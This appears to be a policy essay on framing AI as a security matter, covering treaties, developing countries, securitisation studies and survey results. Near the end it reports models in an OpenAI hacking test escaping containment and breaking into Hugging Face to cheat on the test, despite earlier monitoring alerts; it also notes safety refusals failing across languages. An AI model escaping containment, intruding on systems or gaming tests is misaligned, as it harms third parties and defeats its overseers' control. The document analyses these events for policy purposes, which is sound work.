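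UN members have already tried to unite against criminals, with mixed success. The General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime by consensus in December 2024. The signatories in Hanoi the following October included China, Russia and the European Union, but not the United States. Governments that join must help one another collect electronic evidence about any crime that carries a prison sentence of four years or more, not only hacking. Human rights groups objected that some governments punish journalism or protest that severely. So rival powers can agree on a treaty about criminals, but some may join because they hope to use it against people whom others would not call criminals.

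### What developing countries need from security

Most countries have no frontier laboratory to protect and no seat at a meeting between Trump and Xi, but attackers can reach their digital economies as easily as any others. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Project Glasswing included 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. The UN has 193 members, so at least 178 of them had no organisation in the scheme while participants were using the best available model to repair their software.

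Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety and security help such countries to innovate, because people use digital services only while they trust them. Suppose, with invented figures, that five million people in a poor country use their phones to pay for things. Each saves $30 a year in travel and waiting time and loses an average of $10 to fraud, so each is $20 better off. If scammers with good chatbots raise the average loss to $30, the users gain nothing and many will go back to cash. A fraud detection service that costs $2 per user and holds the loss at $10 would leave each user $18 better off. For the whole country, the service would cost $10 million a year and preserve a net benefit of $90 million.

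Buying such protection from abroad may not be enough. A filter that foreign engineers tuned on English messages can miss a scam in Hausa or Khmer, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in one language may answer it in another. These products need to be tested in the languages their customers speak. Kenya can learn how to do this as a member of the network of testing institutes, which has already compared models in ten languages. A country with trained testers can also judge for itself whether a cheap Chinese model or an expensive American one is safe enough for its tax office.

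#### When security becomes a barrier

Governments of poorer countries also have reasons to distrust the word "security". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Suppliers later agreed among themselves on strict export rules, and countries that had complied with the treaty objected that a club of rich states was withholding technology they had been promised. India never joined the treaty, which it considers discriminatory.

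AI has produced similar worries much faster. The American controls of June applied equally to a nurse in Nairobi and a Chinese intelligence officer. November's chip restrictions apply to data centres outside China, so a company that built one in Southeast Asia to rent to Chinese customers could lose its business without doing anything wrong. Cai warns that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange and the movement of skilled workers as threats. She also says governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

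China benefits from this complaint. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes Chinese firms as arguably ahead in adoption across the Global South, partly because anyone can download their models. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, Xi presented China as a collaborator (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*). A month earlier, the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). But contributors to DigiChina's forum on the conference discussed media reports that China was itself considering restrictions on foreign access to its open models, perhaps from fear of misaligned AI and perhaps to stop its know-how from leaking. If China imposed them, a country that had built its public services on those models would still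 depend on an uncertain supplier.

A security rule does less damage to trade if it depends on what buyers do rather than where they come from. Under a similar principle in world trade law, governments may set technical requirements for goods to protect national security, but the requirements should not restrict trade more than that purpose demands. A rule requiring anyone who runs a powerful hacking model to keep it on a guarded network, record its use and report thefts would meet that standard more easily than a ban on foreigners.

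Even a fair rule can shut out a buyer who can't afford to meet it. If the guarded network costs $2 million a year, a large bank in Singapore will pay, but a public hospital in Malawi will be excluded just as if the rule had named Malawi. Rich governments that want the rule could pay for shared regional facilities or train the staff to run them. They would benefit too, since intruders often launch attacks through badly protected computers in other countries.

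## What does calling AI a security matter do to policy, and what does it leave out?

Researchers have studied how governments describe AI by counting the topics officials write about and the ideas they mention together. These counts provide much less evidence about how the descriptions affect policy, because nobody can observe what governments would have done over the past three years if they had described AI differently.

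### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They drew up 30 labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and marked every passage where one applied. Most of the official texts used either threat language or risk language. In threat language, an enemy endangers something valuable, time is short, and the government needs exceptional measures. Risk language describes harm that could come from many causes, often without an enemy, and proposes prevention and ordinary regulation as the remedy.

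A minister worried about hospital computers could describe the problem as a threat or as a risk. If he called it a threat, he would say that a Russian gang is about to shut down the wards, and ask for emergency powers. In risk language, he would say that old software sometimes fails and sometimes lets intruders in, and ask for yearly inspections.

The clearest contrast is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body created to advise the president and Congress.

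| Share of all codings in the text | Biden's order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Americans writing about an adversary evidently had armed forces in mind more than regulation. The published counts for the 25 texts imply that regulation came up in about 6% of the passages coded as "risk" but in only one of the 255 coded as "adversary", while militarization came up in about 2% of the risk passages and 7% of the adversary passages.

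Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the choice of language depends mainly on the institution, because a defence commission and a White House policy office have different jobs. They also consider whether it depends on the president, but leave that question open. Most of the threat-language documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-language ones from Joe Biden's, but Trump's 2020 order on federal agencies' use of AI was closer to risk language. Comparing the two texts in the table can't settle the question, because they have different authors and were written under different presidents, one before ChatGPT came out and one after.

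The counts also partly reflect a text's subject. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a 2020 briefing on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes non-partisan summaries for legislators. Anyone writing on that subject would mention armed forces often, even in a calm tone.

### Does the language change the measures?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of a few texts from one country and did not measure outcomes. Threat language does not reliably lead to exceptional measures. Biden used the language of risk, yet he invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to secure military supplies, to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models. Trump wrote of theft by adversaries in his order of June 2026 but asked developers only for voluntary cooperation.

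*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 law article, argues that security language mostly prevents regulation. When officials equate AI leadership with national security, it says, they create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a choice with several reasonable answers starts to look like a question of national survival. The article finds that the major AI companies adopted the same argument when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025. Amazon, for instance, told officials that America's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

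The companies' use of the security argument doesn't prove that it worked. In 2026 officials used the same argument to restrict companies, as Howard Lutnick did with his export controls on Anthropic's models. Some of Trump's supporters also want more government action. Mahmood (2026) wrote in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, for the America First Policy Institute, that the release of new models had become a "national security" event.

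The American cases suggest that security language affects the form of regulation more than the amount. Lutnick acted by private letter, and the White House kept its framework for testing new models secret. A consumer protection law would have needed a public text and votes in Congress. But Trump has made trade policy largely by executive action, so he might have dealt with AI in much the same way even if he hadn't called it a security matter.

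### Protecting a nation and protecting humanity

Most of the scientific and technical texts in the American study treat humanity as the thing under threat, which makes them examples of macrosecuritisation. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, for example, Chinese and Western scientists warned of possible catastrophe but asked for research and international governance. Other texts focus on threats to the nation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, wrote in 2024 that America had to defend the "free world" against China.

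Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that national measures can help humanity even when nobody intends them to. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. The government wants to protect its own citizens, but it also makes other countries safer, because an epidemic would cross borders.

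Their other example starts from open rivalry: the United States could make its AI companies guard their model weights better, purely to stop China from copying them. That would also make it harder for terrorists and criminals to get the most capable models. China would lose an advantage but gain some protection from anyone else who might have stolen the weights.

National measures can also make everyone less safe. Governments that see AI as the key to military power may spend more on the race, take less care and find agreements harder to reach. In the most extreme case the two researchers discuss, a country bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from finishing a decisive AI system. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who blames rivalry between great powers for the failure of earlier attempts to unite states against threats to humanity. The collapse of the 1946 plan for international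 control of atomic energy fits his explanation.

They also cite biological weapons as a case where national interest helped make agreement possible. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its enemies, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. A measure that protects humanity only if a rival also adopts it is therefore much riskier than DNA screening or guarding AI model weights, which do some good whatever the rival does.

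The researchers conclude that the specific policy measure matters more than whether officials say they are defending a nation or humanity. This makes their theory more useful for judging policies than for predicting them.

### Chinese and European texts

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared 11 American, 11 Chinese and nine European Union policy documents from 2015 to 2023. All three governments described AI as a tool for solving social problems and as a military capability, and presented its risks as manageable. A White House office warned in 2020 that not using AI because of "perceived or potential harms" could be "just as problematic", because people would lose its benefits.

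Schmid and colleagues explain this optimism with the concept of ontological security, which means feeling secure in one's identity rather than physically safe. When a government promises AI that is reliable, explainable and under human control, it reassures its citizens and confirms its view of itself as competent and in charge.

Governments can evidently warn about a rival's AI while playing down the dangers of their own. Officials who assume that careful engineering will keep AI under control may be badly prepared for a model that doesn't follow its instructions. But only one of the 31 documents dates from 2023, so the study can't show whether governments became less confident after ChatGPT. The two researchers also each coded half the documents and then compared impressions, which is a weaker check than having both code all of them.

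In more recent policy texts, governments seem to mean different things by the same words. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms appeared close together in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in European texts, as in rules for machinery or medical devices, and with "robustness" and "reliability" in American ones. In Chinese texts, *anquan* (safety or security) was closest to "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU regulates AI as a product, the United States as a technical system and China as part of the social order, and that these differences make coordination fail even when everybody wants it.

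The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for America. Guo and Zhang counted words inside a moving window of 15 words, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Health" appears in 975 European windows, but "robustness" appears in only 15 American ones, so the main American finding probably comes from a single sentence. Their broader conclusion is also too strong, since the American and British testing institutes have run joint evaluations, and China and the United States have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

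It can be hard to tell whether a text is about national security. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, sorted 883 policy documents by theme. They differed mainly over whether a document belonged under "national security" or "safety and security", especially when it dealt with cybersecurity. A rule that makes power companies repair their software, for example, could fit either theme, because it protects the nation from spies and customers from blackouts.

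### What American practitioners fear

Some people who work in national security don't see AI mainly as a weapon in an enemy's hands. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 Americans between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom were working or had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

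| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; security flaws in AI systems 39%; people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
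| Effect of AI on the risk of escalation between the US and China | Increases it 54%; reduces it 7% |

Misuse came first, as one would expect from people whose job is to deal with adversaries. But many of them also feared losing control of AI, which could happen without an adversary. This is evidence against the idea that a career in security makes people overlook other risks.

The sample limits how far these results apply. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. They acknowledge this possible bias and say the results probably don't carry over to other countries.

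#### How much risk is acceptable?

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), "a majority of national security experts" put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the actual and the acceptable risk, or about 34 of the 111 people surveyed. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, and some of them may have thought the risk slightly below their limit. About 25 people, or 45% of the 56, clearly thought the risk too high.

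Respondents disagreed widely about the limit on acceptable risk. While 35% would accept only a chance of catastrophe below 1%, 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Engineers in older industries usually work to such a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that a democratic society should decide whether to accept it.

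Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and some AI safety groups of using talk of an arms race with China to make that decision themselves. They argue that this lowers the standards for military AI and could weaken the country the technology is meant to protect, because an enemy can exploit an unreliable system. Some later official language supports their concern. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Department of War said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

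But officials of an elected government wrote that sentence, so technologists are not the only people who accept lower standards. Respondents may not share the department's view. When given a choice between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

### Harm without an attacker

Accidents can be as serious as attacks, even in the most sensitive parts of national defence. Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, answered extra questions about nuclear forces. Of these, 62% ranked false or ambiguous warnings from AI systems among the leading risks, along with people's tendency to trust a machine when time is short. The group most feared accidental nuclear use, rather than a deliberate attack.

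Something close to that happened without modern AI in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system needed better testing and a person with enough time and confidence to doubt its warnings. Better security would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the system.

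Discrimination is even further from what a security specialist looks for. Suppose a bank's AI model turns down creditworthy mortgage applicants from one ethnic group because it has learned from decades of unfair decisions. Security inspectors would find no intruder, stolen data or altered weights, and the model could pass every test described so far while continuing to reject these applicants for years.

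Leaving discrimination out of security policy is defensible if another public body has the money and powers to deal with it. An anti-discrimination regulator may well handle it better than security specialists would. Peter Kyle made a similar argument when he removed bias from the remit of Britain's AI Security Institute. But a government that describes AI mainly as a threat from enemies may give the regulator little attention or money. The word counts can't show whether this has happened. Comparing the budgets and staff of security bodies and anti-discrimination regulators over several years would be better evidence.

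### When the government does the harm

A government can also harm people with a system that works as its officials intended. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automated calculations rather than modern AI, compared welfare payments with yearly tax records and demanded money from people who often owed nothing. It raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned it. Officials had presented the scheme as protecting public money from overpayment and fraud. The people affected needed protection from the state, through courts, journalists and a right of appeal.

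Ole Wæver, one of the founders of securitisation theory, warned in 1993 that states could use security claims to expand their power without justification. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply his warning to AI. They note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. They also discuss a much more extreme possibility, in which a government puts everybody under surveillance to stop anyone from building a dangerous technology.

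The expansion may already be under way in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *Securitising AI*, a study of the three countries, finds that their governments use AI both to justify security measures and to carry them out, through predictive policing and the identification of people by their faces or other physical features. It argues that exceptional measures have become part of everyday administration. But these monarchies tightly restricted political opposition long before modern AI, so the study is better evidence of how AI strengthens existing control than of what security language would do in a democracy.

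In the United States, contract talks between Anthropic and the Department of War broke down in early 2026 over the use of AI for choosing targets with autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The department designated the company a supply chain risk. That designation is meant to protect the armed forces from unreliable suppliers, but the department applied it to an American company that was in dispute with it over limits on surveillance.

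In securitisation theory, exceptional measures need an audience that accepts them, and Americans seem to accept the threat more readily than the measures. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that grew out of the National Security Commission on AI, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within two decades. But when Morning Consult (2026) polled 1,976 adults on 25 February, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. Respondents also opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, by 45% to 35%. The two polls covered different questions, and people might accept such measures more readily after an attack.

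The practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had a similar order of priorities. Of those surveyed, 96% wanted a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could lead to escalation between states. A rule against AI in mass surveillance had the least support of any they considered, at 52%. Although that is still a majority, the lower support is a reason not to let security agencies set the limits on their own surveillance.

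### The break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and proof that capable AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

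There were other cases that summer. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report several incidents in July and August in which models broke out of their intended limits and acted against real systems, citing disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The incident is hard to classify under the definitions used so far. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own models had acted against its intentions, but an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was behind it. Its staff had to stop the intruder without waiting to find out whether anybody had sent it.

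#### Would security work have stopped it?

Defenders of the security approach can reply that the same protections work with or without an attacker. Hugging Face closed the routes the models had used and replaced its passwords and keys, which would also keep out a human thief. OpenAI isolated its test environments better, restricted their internet access, tightened control of model weights and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. A company worried only about Chinese spies would have good reason to take most of these steps.

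Government tests of hacking ability help assess both the risk that criminals will use a model to break into well-defended networks and the risk that a model will break in without being asked, for example to find the answers to a test. But the tests measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it would do the same thing unasked.

The reply is strong on containing a misbehaving model but weaker on noticing and correcting one. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The alarm had worked, but OpenAI did not understand why the models were behaving that way or what they might do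 next. It has since also set stricter requirements for its models' alignment throughout their development.

Prosecution and sanctions do not work against a model, and its makers had not intended the break-in, so regulators need rules on what developers must do before and during risky tests. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the sponsors cited the incident as an example and that the bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems.

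It is uncertain whether such a switch would work. The survey asked practitioners, mostly cybersecurity specialists, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. Of the 42 who responded, 28% were somewhat confident and none were highly confident. Almost half said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

Security work can protect people from many AI systems that misbehave without an attacker, provided that engineers treat the model itself as a possible threat. It does much less for a family denied a mortgage because of a biased model, or for a citizen whose government misuses AI, because in those cases the system may be secure and fully under its owner's control.
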